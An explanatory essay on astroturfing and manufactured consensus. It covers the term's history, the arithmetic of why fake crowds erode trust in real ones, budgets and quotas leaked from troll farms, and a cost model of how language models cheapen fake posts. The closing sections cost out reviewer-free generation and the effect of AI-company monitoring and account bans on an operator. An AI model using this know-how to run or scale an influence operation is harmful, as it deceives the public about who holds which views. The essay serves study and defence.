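# How language models change the economics of astroturfing and manufactured consensus

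## What is astroturfing, and why does an apparent crowd persuade?

Astroturfing is the faking of popular support. A company, party, government or lobby group directs many people, or invents them, and has them speak as ordinary members of the public. Its defining features are that the organiser stays hidden and the participants pose as independent of one another. Merriam-Webster's definition of *astroturfing* similarly emphasises a seemingly spontaneous movement that a concealed group starts and controls. The practice occurs in lobbying, elections, foreign propaganda and product reviews. For most of its history, people had to write every letter or comment. Computer programs called language models can now do that writing.

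### Where the words come from

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, which the Houston Astrodome laid on its baseball field in 1966. "Grass roots" was already the political term for ordinary people and their local organising, and most accounts credit Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas, with the play on words. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) reprints the Washington Post story of 7 August 1985 that quoted him. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million to generate 1.6 million pieces of mail to Congress, a little over three dollars apiece, against plans to tax employee benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies. Bentsen, who had received a mountain of these cards and letters, remarked that a Texan "can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" and added, "This is generated mail." Many of the legislators working on the tax bill thought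 the campaign was overkill.

Bentsen popularised the metaphor but did not invent it. The essayist Sam Smith had described the populist politicians of 1972 as salesmen selling Astroturf, and a Nebraska newspaper used the comparison in 1976. The anecdote has also changed in the retelling. In the 1985 newspaper text, the letters concerned insurance. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) repeats a version in which they concerned a tax on alcohol, but leaves open whether the story is accurate.

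Manufactured consensus is the false impression, created on purpose, that many independent people agree. The phrase comes from Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda largely by interviewing the people who make it. *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* (Woolley and Guilbeault, 2017) used it to describe how bots (automated accounts) gave a candidate the illusion of popularity online during the 2016 presidential campaign in order to build real support. Woolley later used the phrase as a book title. Park (2026) explains in a review that it plays on *Manufacturing Consent*, the 1988 book by Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky about how elite-controlled mass media engineer the public's approval. The propagandists Woolley describes fake the approval first, hoping that people will join what looks like the majority.

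Woolley described an early case in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*. During a Massachusetts election, Tea Party activists used bots to make it look as if hundreds of people were suddenly calling the candidate Martha Coakley anti-Catholic, a damaging charge in that state. Ordinary users and influencers picked up the accusation, and newspapers then wrote about it.

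### Influence operations and Meta's term

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. Astroturfing is one kind. Another is passing a forged document to a journalist, which needs no crowd. Some definitions are looser. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) quotes Facebook's definition from that year, "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", which the company applied even to openly state-controlled media. CJR pointed out that many posts in private groups could also fit it.

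Platforms, above all Facebook's owner Meta, use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that most of what these campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if authentic people had posted it. The campaigns deceive people about who is speaking and how popular or trustworthy the speakers are. Facebook therefore acted on the accounts' behaviour, regardless of whether their posts were true.

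Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy has narrowed the term to sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Older versions, preserved in the policy's change log, also banned misleading users about the popularity of content. That behavior, which is almost exactly manufactured consensus, is no longer listed. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, conclude that most activity the term once covered may now stay on the platform. Meta's takedown counts therefore include only what its definition covers in a given year and leave out a good deal of astroturfing.

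### Hard cases

Alloing and colleagues ask separately whether the citizens who appear are genuine and whether the sponsor is open about its part. Everyday use of the word "astroturfing" doesn't distinguish these questions, but both matter in borderline cases.

If a brewery pays a hundred drinkers to praise its beer and labels every post as an advertisement, nobody mistakes the posts for a hundred spontaneous opinions. Without the label, the campaign is astroturfing, even if all hundred like the beer. CJR describes a real undisclosed campaign in which a US marketing firm, working for clients such as the conservative group Turning Point USA, recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and comment on various pages. The teenagers were real people, and some may have believed everything they wrote, but they were not unaffiliated. People argued about the case at the time because, as CJR also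 notes, campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting.

A union that sends its members a form letter to sign is not astroturfing, because the members are real, they know what they are signing, and a legislator who receives two thousand identical letters under the union's name can see where they came from. She correctly learns that two thousand members were willing to sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* describes a Washington lobbyist who drafts an angry letter and finds a compliant local to place it in the hometown paper. This is astroturfing, even with only one letter and a genuine signature, because readers take the lobbyist's argument for a neighbour's.

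Volunteers who share a script are harder to classify, because genuine movements routinely coordinate too. Rogers and Righetti cite animal rights activists who receive instructions by mailing list and then flood chosen pages with the same message, and they report that they could not identify the authentic networks on Facebook from coordination tactics alone. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, treat a German campaign for Covid-19 vaccination as genuine although its participants openly coordinated to some degree, posting personal messages under a common hashtag. They argue that people in such movements mostly respond to cues from their peers, whereas an astroturfing campaign runs on instructions from a centre. The useful test is whether the audience can see the script, as it can when copied slogans on placards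 make their common origin obvious.

Software can now hide this coordination. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser sends an instruction through an app and a language model turns it into a differently worded post for each supporter, matched to that person's background and usual style. The supporters then publish the posts from their own verified accounts. It cites reporting on one such product, LogiVote, which has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The paper classes cyborg propaganda as new because it combines the real human identities that botnets lack with the algorithmic scale that traditional astroturfing lacks. By the definition above, it is still astroturfing whenever the organiser is hidden. A reader who sees five thousand such posts would be right to think that five thousand people were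 willing to publish them, but wrong to think that each person wrote their own post or decided to post unprompted.

The remaining case, true claims posted by fake people, is clearly astroturfing because the crowd is fake even when the content is true. Alloing and colleagues note that astroturf messages can support verified information. Fact-checking is therefore a poor defence, because a checker can confirm that electricity prices rose without learning whether the forty people complaining about it exist.

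### Why independent voices count as evidence

Crowds persuade partly through conformity. People like to be on the side that seems to be winning, and ranking algorithms, which treat likes and shares as signs of interest, show them more of whatever seems popular. Experiments such as the one in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) try to measure how far fake crowds shift opinion by exploiting this. But people also have a sensible reason to heed a crowd. If its members have looked at a question separately, each adds evidence, because their individual mistakes are unlikely all to point the same way. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* paper on groups of AI-controlled accounts that could fabricate consensus, bases much of its argument on this. Schroeder and colleagues write that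 a crowd's pooled judgement can beat an expert's, but that the effect depends critically on the judgements being independent.

Suppose each person supports a true claim with probability 2/3 and a false claim with probability 1/3. One person's support is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so it doubles the odds that the claim is true. If five people consider the claim separately and all support it, the odds double five times, which multiplies them by 32. Someone who began undecided, at even odds, should now be about 97% confident that the claim is true.

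If one person wrote all five messages, the other four add no evidence, so the odds double only once, and only if that person was giving an honest opinion. If an organiser would have paid for the messages whether the claim was true or false, they are not evidence and the odds don't change.

Usually the reader does not know which situation she is in. Say there is a 10% chance that an operator is producing all five supporters whatever the truth, and a 90% chance that they are genuine and independent. Then:

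- if the claim is true, five supporters appear with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/3)⁵, about 0.219;
- if the claim is false, they appear with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵, about 0.104.

Dividing one by the other gives about 2.1, so the undecided reader should move to roughly 68% confidence, compared with 97% if she had no suspicion. With a 10% doubt, five voices should persuade her hardly more than one voice she could trust.

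The fall is so steep because five genuine people would all support a false claim only once in 243 times. When a false claim does have five supporters, an operator is nearly always the explanation. If the chance of an operator is 1%, the factor is still about 10, and at 50% it is 1.1. If the operator steps in only for false claims, with the same 10% chance, five supporters multiply the odds by 1.3. A bigger crowd doesn't make the evidence stronger. Twenty unanimous supporters would multiply the odds by about a million if all were genuine, but with a 10% chance of an operator they multiply them by only 1.003, because twenty genuine people almost never all agree, even on a true claim. That last figure depends on unanimity, and a crowd with some dissenters would look more natural. The model also assumes that the reader knows how many people considered the claim, but on social media she can't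 see those who scrolled past.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the five people are real, so five sincere citizens with a true grievance also get 2.1 instead of the 32 they deserve. Cheap faking makes genuine crowds less persuasive too. The loss depends on how likely readers think fakery is, which may be far from the actual likelihood. CJR reports that Facebook uses the term "perception hacking" for operators' attempts to exploit this gap by convincing people that foreign influence has been more effective than it was.

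In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, discusses X's recent announcement that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts. Some 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the profits of data-centre companies. These accounts were exploiting worries that many Americans sincerely hold. Politicians soon described all 200,000 accounts as manufacturing opposition to data centres. DiResta warns against using foreign involvement as an excuse to dismiss the real opponents, a mistake she says some on the left made with "Russian bots" after 2016.

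### What changes when the writing is cheap

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next. To write, it predicts a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a complaint about a tax bill in the voice of a retired nurse, then for two hundred more from other people in other towns, and get them all within minutes. The program usually picks among the likely next words with some randomness, so the same request yields different wording each time. Some models run only on their developer's servers, where the company can watch for abuse. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company being able to monitor their use. Developers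 also build AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting and replying, with little human input.

Before language models, an organiser who wanted a large crowd could pay people to write original messages or copy one message many times. Paying writers was expensive, and leaked files from troll farms give figures for it. Copying was cheap but easy to spot. Kunst and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scale and stealth, and argue that AI ends it by bringing the cost of producing one more post close to zero. Another fake supporter is worth having to an organiser as long as it brings in more than it costs, so cheaper posts can make a larger fake crowd worthwhile.

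Language models could make fake crowds cheaper, larger and more influential, but each of these effects needs separate evidence. Production may become cheaper without growing, if an operator cuts staff and posts as much as before. It may grow without gaining influence, if hardly anyone sees the extra posts. Writing was also never the only expense, since a fake supporter needs an account that looks real and an audience that notices it. Even if fake crowds become neither larger nor more influential, people may trust genuine crowds less once they know how cheap faking has become.

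## What do leaked files and court records show about human-run troll farms?

A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to run fake accounts and write posts or comments. Outsiders have learned about troll farms' costs from hackers, undercover reporters, former staff and American prosecutors. Most of this evidence concerns Russia, though one large archive comes from a Chinese district. Even genuine internal documents can be wrong, because staff reported their output to managers, managers reported to whoever was paying, and both had reason to exaggerate.

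### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg company that Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer with Russian state contracts, financed to run fake accounts. It registered in July 2013, and an undercover reporter got inside within months. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, she learned that staff had to post about 100 times a day on set themes. The manager who interviewed her said the company hired people because robots, which could raise the number of visits to a site, work mechanically and are sometimes banned by the search engine Yandex.

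In 2014 a hacker group calling itself Anonymous International gave journalists several hundred emails sent to the supposed head of the IRA's English-language project. According to the emails, as reported in BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America*, staff were expected to comment on news articles 50 times a day. Each also had to run six Facebook accounts, posting at least three times a day and joining group discussions, and have 500 Facebook subscribers by the end of the first month. On Twitter, each had to run ten accounts and tweet 50 times a day. The IRA employed more than 600 people and was on course to budget over $10 million for the year, half of it in cash.

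An internal report dated 21 May 2014, released by the same hackers, suggests that quota was ambitious. The project had a $75,000 trial period that began on 10 April. According to BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans*, its staff left a little over 2,500 comments on 30 news sites, tweeted 1,220 times, and wrote 85 Facebook posts and 175 forum posts. The April budget covered 25 employees, presumably not all of them writers, but 25 writers meeting the quota would have left 2,500 comments in two days. The $75,000, which included start-up costs, works out to about $19 for each of the roughly 4,000 items. The staff also made five videos, one of which had 50 views when BuzzFeed News found it.

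The project's leader denied ever having worked for the IRA and called the documents an "unsuccessful provocation". BuzzFeed conceded that their authenticity was hard to prove, but noted that nobody had shown any of the group's earlier leaks to be false. In the emails, an IRA accountant also cleared payments with an accountant at Concord, Prigozhin's catering group, as American prosecutors later alleged on their own evidence.

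A former employee gave the next set of papers to Andrei Soshnikov of the weekly *Moi Region*, who published them in March 2015. Global Voices (2015) translated the rules for blog posts. Each post had to use the day's keywords in its headline and text, include a picture or video, and be at least 700 characters long on the day shift or 1,000 on the night shift. Managers did not count posts that broke any of these rules.

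The same papers include a daily brief from 28 February 2015, the day after the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered. Staff were instructed to suggest that Ukrainian officials might be involved and that the killing was a provocation meant to bring people into the streets. That day "Natalya Drozdova", a persona (an invented identity under which an account posts), wrote that she had been reading about the murder all morning and was more and more convinced that his own side had sacrificed him. The employee behind her kept up profiles on five platforms. Most of what "Natalya" posted was harmless, including parodies of *Fifty Shades of Grey* and a request for advice after a row with a shopping-mall janitor. Those posts also took working time, and their only purpose was to make the political ones believable.

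### Pay and budgets

Staff earned decent money for a first job. BuzzFeed News' *Here Are Some Job Ads For The Russian Troll Factory* (2018) reports on advertisements from 2014 and 2015 that offered 40,000 rubles a month to social media specialists and content managers, and 60,000 to a programmer. A former employee told TIME that he had earned 45,000 rubles, about $700 at the time, which was well above starting pay in journalism, the career he wanted. But one applicant complained of two unpaid eight-hour trial days, and the fine for arriving late was reportedly 500 rubles.

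Writers who could pass as American cost about twice as much. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) summarises an investigation of the IRA that year by the Russian magazine RBC, whose sources said the American department paid 80,000 to 120,000 rubles a month and had up to 90 people at its peak. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed* (2017), which also drew on RBC, reports that night-shift "internet operators" had started at 40,000 to 50,000 rubles when the American campaign began in March 2015.

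In February 2018 a grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency (IRA). The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), lists IRA departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. Two IRA managers toured nine U.S. states in June 2014 to gather material, and more than 80 employees worked on the American project by July 2016. In September 2016 the monthly budget passed 73 million rubles ($1.25 million), including about a million rubles in bonuses.

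That sum paid for all of "Project Lakhta", which targeted audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. Journalists have often treated it as the cost of meddling in the American election, as The Daily Beast's *Secret Documents From Russia's Election Trolls Leak* (2018) did. Eighty people on the salaries RBC reported would have cost 6.4 to 9.6 million rubles a month, or 9 to 13% of the total.

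The best figures for actual spending come from an affidavit by the FBI agent David Holt in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018). The affidavit, which supports a criminal complaint, quotes budgets that the project's chief accountant sent to Concord. The project spent about 720 million rubles ($12 million) in 2016 and 733 million ($12.2 million) in 2017. The accountant itemised rent, rubbish collection, domain names, proxy servers (which disguise where a computer is), advertising, and payments to "activists" and "bloggers". For January to June 2018, she listed about 3.7 million rubles for advertisements on Facebook, 385,000 for advertisements on Instagram, and 1.1 million for Twitter "bloggers" and "developing accounts". Together these come to less than 1% of the 650 million rubles proposed for those six months.

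Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) cites records that put the staff at about 500. With that many employees, the 2016 spending works out to 120,000 rubles per employee per month, while an ordinary writer earned 40,000 to 50,000. Higher pay in the American department explains some of the gap, and some of the money went to several news companies that shared the budget. Even so, rank-and-file writers' wages probably made up less than half of the operation's cost.

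No court has tested these allegations against the individuals, who were in Russia and unlikely to stand trial. The budget figures are still fairly trustworthy because they come from funding requests and payment records, which no one wrote to impress the public. Markelov writes in *The Kremlin's 'troll factory'* that Prigozhin and his colleagues later confirmed researchers' findings about the IRA's operations abroad. Headcounts are less certain, with estimates ranging from more than 250 to more than 600, depending on the year and who was counting.

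### A shift at Cyber Front Z

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a "patriotic movement" called Cyber Front Z began hiring commenters in St Petersburg. A reporter for the local news site Fontanka took a job there. *Cybertroops for the domestic front* (Klochkova, 2022) reports that the job paid 45,000 rubles a month in cash for shifts of two days on and two days off, and required 200 comments a day of two or three sentences each. About a hundred people worked each shift. The recruiter said participants had already been doing similar work, writing comments like the ones under goods for sale online.

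Supervisors, whom the staff called curators, did much of the work. Klochkova's curator handed out Google accounts and passwords and posted links to videos in a group chat. He supplied talking points and sent a screenshot of a sample comment for everyone to imitate. At the end of the day he asked them for screenshots of all their comments, with a count. Another curator phoned her when she missed her next shift.

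Working two days on and two off, an employee had about 15 shifts a month, or 3,000 comments at the quota of 200 per shift. The monthly wage of 45,000 rubles, then about $440, made the cost per comment 15 rubles, or roughly 15 US cents. If everyone on two shifts of 100 people met the quota, the operation would have produced 600,000 comments a month for about $88,000 in wages.

Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked Cyber Front Z to people who had worked with the IRA. Meta removed 1,037 of the group's Instagram accounts, more than half of which its automated systems had caught soon after they were created. Staff wrote most comments from scratch and often responded to the specific post, which Meta took as a sign of deliberate, labour-intensive work, but they made no serious attempt to build believable personas. In March the group targeted a post by Finland's defence minister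 and boasted of controlling the "info (battle) field", but just over 20 of the 255 accounts that commented were its own, and almost 200 were from Ukraine. Some employees also posted pro-Ukrainian comments, possibly as sabotage.

Hiring also risked exposure because it brought strangers into the building. Fontanka published its exposé only ten days after the jobs were advertised, and reporters had walked into the IRA in a similar way in 2013.

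### The officials of Zhanggong

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails to and from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, China. The case involves no troll farm in the usual sense, but the emails contain posts by the government's hidden commenters. Chinese internet users had long called these commenters the "50-cent party", after a rumoured payment of half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017) analysed the emails systematically in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* and extracted 43,757 of these posts.

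More than 200 government agencies, including the sports bureau, the tax bureau and the district court, had written 99.3% of the posts. The researchers found no evidence that staff were paid per post or received any extra pay, and guess that commenting was part of the job or counted in performance reviews. They also found no evidence of bots. Staff emailed copies of their posts to the propaganda office to claim credit, and the office reported to higher offices. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the office sent an email at 5:30 one afternoon that labelled the event terrorism. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to the city authorities hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

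King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 leaked posts and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued a controversial point, although most journalists and scholars had assumed that these commenters argued with the government's critics. They estimated that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, thanks and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. In case staff had sent in only their blandest work, the researchers also collected 167,977 posts directly from the accounts named in the emails. About 6% of these were argumentative. The posts also came in bursts, several of them around events or holidays that could bring crowds into the streets. The researchers concluded that the purpose was to change the subject, but they did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

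Their best-known figure, 448 million posts a year across China, is an extrapolation in four steps:

1. The archive held 30,215 posts from one 365-day period. On Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, the researchers found 1,031 accounts in the district that seemed to exist only for this work, and the emails mentioned 202 of those. Assuming that the emails had captured the same share of posts as of accounts, they multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202 and got 154,216.
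2. Dividing by the district's roughly 290,000 internet users gave 0.531 posts per user.
3. Applying that rate to Jiangxi province gave 10.65 million posts.
4. Dividing by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

The first step multiplies the total fivefold and depends on how the researchers identified the accounts. They counted any account that had commented on or forwarded a post from the district government and had ten or fewer followers. To check the method, they posed as ordinary users, messaged the owners of similar accounts around the country, and asked in flattering terms whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance". Of those who answered, 59% said they did, compared with 57% of known government commenters and 19% of other users. Only about 6.5% of the people they messaged answered.

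The last two steps are inconsistent, because the third implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi and the fourth divides by 14.68 million. Using the same count in both steps keeps the rate at 0.531 and lowers the national total to about 328 million. That is still an enormous operation, and King and colleagues set out their assumptions so that others could adjust them. The archive looks sound. They checked its names, telephone numbers, accounts and posts against outside sources, and every one matched, though nobody knows how the emails got out.

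### The Social Design Agency's claims

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian firm behind Doppelganger, an influence campaign against Western support for Ukraine that began in 2022. In 2024, an anonymous source gave the firm's files to German media and, according to FinChannel (2024), said the company had been hacked. Laine and Morozova (2024), in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory*, found that the files matched SDA papers that the FBI had just made public. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, later reviewed more than 3,000 of the documents for Lund University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The files are almost certainly genuine, but the firm's claims in them may be false.

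In one report, SDA claimed that its "Russian Digital Army" posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That is about 280,000 a day, or 35,000 for each of the eight "commentators" in its staff records, which also list "ideologists" and a "bot farm operator". At Cyber Front Z's rate, the firm would have needed 1,400 people commenting every day. Either software posted nearly all of the comments, presumably with much repetition, or the firm invented much of the total. Quotas for individual projects were far smaller. A project aimed at Germany and France, for example, had a quota of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments under articles.

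Briefs for these comments followed a template. One specified a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman who wanted to cut military aid to Ukraine and Israel. Others reused the 38-year-old persona as a German worried about industry and a Pole angry about food prices.

The SDA needed to impress its clients, chiefly the Russian presidential administration, and the leak includes a promotional video styled as a film trailer. The firm also chose targets that could be met even if its work had no effect. Its German project would count as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany reached 20% in the polls, and it set a similar target for the National Rally in France. After the far right gained seats in the European Parliament in 2024, the firm reported "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". It also claimed to have created a meme mocking Ukraine's president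 that Elon Musk shared and other users reshared 86,000 times.

The FBI mentioned an SDA list of more than 2,800 influencers, many of them American lawmakers. *Doppelganger Debunking* (emptywheel, 2024) points out that the firm was monitoring these people, and that its plans for "working with influencers" included reusing what they had already said. Some commentators exaggerated the firm's influence by taking the list for a payroll.

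Other operators have also padded their results, faking support to convince clients as well as the public. In the same 2022 report, Meta described a network run by Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm, that appeared to have bought likes partly to show the firm's backers that the campaigns were working. Cyber Front Z publicly urged its Telegram followers to flood particular posts while its paid staff commented from fake accounts. Meta thought the staff comments were probably meant to make the public appeal look effective.

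### What a post cost

Supervision took up so much effort because paid writers have little reason to care whether a campaign works. Schoch and colleagues, whose cases include the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections, explain that the organiser doesn't know how little effort a writer put into a fake identity, so the writer copies text and reuses accounts unless the organiser pays for close monitoring. Managers used minimum lengths, disallowed posts, screenshots and emailed copies to check how much someone had written, but these methods could not measure whether the writing had persuaded anybody.

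*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) starts its cost model from several of these Russian sources. It estimates that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives a cost of 6 cents to $1.91 a post, with an average of 44 cents. The low end of the wage range assumes 160 to 240 working hours a month, more than Cyber Front Z's schedule seems to have required.

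Pay, quotas and output in the table are as reported, but every cost per post is an inference. The range for the IRA's staff in 2014 assumes that they worked 22 days a month and, as Musser does, that the cash half of the budget went on wages. The lower end applies if one person did the commenting, tweeting and Facebook posting, and the upper end applies if the 50 comments were a full day's work.

| Operation | Source | Reported pay or budget | Reported quota or output | Inferred cost per post |
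|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA, 2014 | BuzzFeed | $5 million a year in cash for 600 staff | 50 comments a day, or 100 to 120 items in all | $0.26 to $0.63, wages only |
| IRA trial on American sites, 2014 | BuzzFeed News | $75,000 | About 4,000 items delivered | About $19, all costs |
| IRA content staff, 2014–15 | BuzzFeed News | 40,000 rubles a month | Number of posts not reported | Unknown |
| IRA American department, to 2017 | Meduza | 80,000 to 120,000 rubles a month | Not reported | Unknown |
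| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | Klochkova | 45,000 rubles a month | 200 comments a shift | 15 rubles ($0.15), wages only |
| Zhanggong district, 2013–14 | King and colleagues | No extra pay found | 43,757 posts in the archive | Unknown |
| SDA, 2024 | Laine and Morozova | Not reported | 33.9 million comments claimed in four months | Unknown |

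## How much does a language model save on writing?

The fullest answer comes from the 2023 cost model that supplied the wage range in the previous section. Musser built it to settle a disagreement between researchers who expected propagandists to take up language models quickly and others who doubted they would bother, because the writing was already cheap and people would still have to check a model's output. Musser compares three ways an operator can produce a large number of short posts: paying people to write them, paying people to check drafts from a model that a company runs and monitors, or paying people to check drafts from an open-weight model on the operator's own machines.

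### Paying a reviewer instead of a writer

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. Musser estimated that Russian troll farms paid an average of 44 cents per post, with a range from 6 cents to $1.91.

With a language model, the same person asks for drafts, reads them and decides which to post. The cost then depends on three more quantities:

- α (alpha) is how many times faster the person can request and review a draft than write a post, so one reviewer gets through αL drafts an hour.
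- IC, the inference cost, is the price of running the model to get one draft.
- p is the share of drafts good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit.

Each draft costs w/(αL) in the reviewer's time, plus IC. The operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post, so a post costs

(w/(αL) + IC) / p.

The model saves money if this is less than w/L. Running a model costs little compared with wages, so we can leave out IC for a rough answer. The condition is then w/(αLp) < w/L, which simplifies to α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, the reviewer has to get through drafts more than four times as fast as she could write posts.

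Suppose a human-written post costs 44 cents on average, reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing a post, half of the drafts are usable, and each draft costs one cent to generate. Each draft then costs 9.8 cents, including 8.8 cents for review. The operator needs two drafts on average to get one usable post, so a post costs 19.6 cents, a saving of about 55%. With a free model, it would cost 17.6 cents, a saving of 60%. The difference is only about five percentage points because the reviewer's time already accounts for nine-tenths of the cost.

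As IC goes to zero, the saving approaches 1 − 1/(αp), whatever the wage:

| Reviewing speed | 25% of drafts usable | 50% usable | 75% usable | All usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast as writing | Costs double | No saving | 33% | 50% |
| Five times as fast | 20% | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Ten times as fast | 60% | 80% | 87% | 90% |

Nobody had timed people reviewing propaganda, so Musser let α range from 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers using AI code completion. One study implied a speed-up of at least 2.3 and another about 4.3. Short comments may well be quicker to check than code. A Cyber Front Z commenter who wrote 20 to 25 comments an hour spent about two and a half to three minutes on each. At five times that speed, a reviewer would have about half a minute to request and read two or three sentences.

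Musser then drew every uncertain quantity at random from its range 10,000 times and averaged the results. A model became worth using once about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. Over a campaign of ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts would save about $3 million (range $430,000 to $9.4 million), or nearly 70% of the writing bill. A free model would lower the average threshold only to about 20%.

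### Taking the reviewer away

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Musser counted 40 tokens for a short post and priced it at 0.24 cents on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Musser set the upper limit for this cost ten times higher, to allow for operators who run a model less efficiently on their own equipment.

OpenAI now charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. Suppose the instructions for each post take 500 tokens, enough for a persona, some talking points and the message to answer. The instructions would cost 0.005 cents and a 40-token post 0.002 cents. Ten million such posts would cost $700, or $350 at the company's batch rates, compared with $4.4 million for human writers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, advertises its V4-Flash model at $0.14 per million input tokens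 and $0.28 per million output tokens, so the same post would cost about 0.008 cents.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card*, a higher reasoning effort can change how many tokens a request uses, and so what it costs. With 500 tokens of reasoning per post, ten million posts from GPT-6 Luna would cost $3,200. The same posts would cost $320,000 from GPT-6 Astra, which is a hundred times as expensive per token, though an operator hardly needs Astra to write comments under videos.

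| Method | Cost per post | Ten million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Person writes | 44 cents | $4.4 million |
| Model drafts at 1 cent each, person reviews, half usable | 19.6 cents | $1.96 million |
| Free model drafts, person reviews, half usable | 17.6 cents | $1.76 million |
| GPT-6 Astra with reasoning, no reviewer | 3.2 cents | $320,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna with reasoning, no reviewer | 0.032 cents | $3,200 |
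| GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, no reviewer | 0.007 cents | $700 |

Removing the reviewer cuts the cost of a post from 17.6 cents to a small fraction of a cent. In 2023 Musser thought most campaigns would keep one because they needed consistent, believable posts. The exception was a campaign meant only to distract, like the cheerleading by officials in Zhanggong, where the quality of any one post hardly matters. If a person checks one draft in ten, review costs about 0.9 cents per post. An operator could also have a model check every draft, which would roughly double a cost of a few hundredths of a cent per post. Posting without any checks can be embarrassing. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message in the spring of 2023.

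Prices have fallen steeply since then. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. A post with the same 500-token instructions would cost 1.74 cents on that model, about 250 times as much as on GPT-6 Luna. Most of that is for the instructions, which are not included in Musser's 0.24 cents.

Economists prefer to measure the cost of reaching a fixed score on a standard test, rather than compare the prices of two different models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this cost falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, and cites other estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as a thousandfold. Even a threefold fall each year compounds to 27-fold over three years. These tests measure reasoning and knowledge, and a fake comment needs much less of either, so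 an operator can use cheaper models than the ones the studies track.

Later estimates also put the cost of generating text close to zero. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven language models produce 5,880 false or misleading news articles on 60 topics from real news coverage. The cheapest models produced an article for about a tenth of a cent. Checking the articles' claims with an AI agent that could search the web cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating the articles. A human fact-checker would presumably cost far more than the agent.

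### What monitoring by AI companies costs an operator

When an AI company catches propagandists using a model on its servers, it can close their accounts. Musser treats each ban as lost working time, because somebody has to find a new email or internet address and sign up again. Each ban costs between half an hour and two hours of a worker's pay, $6.84 on average, an assumption that Musser admits may be generous to the companies. If P is this penalty and λ (lambda) is the chance that any one draft leads to a ban, monitoring adds Pλ to the cost of every draft. A post now costs

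(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p.

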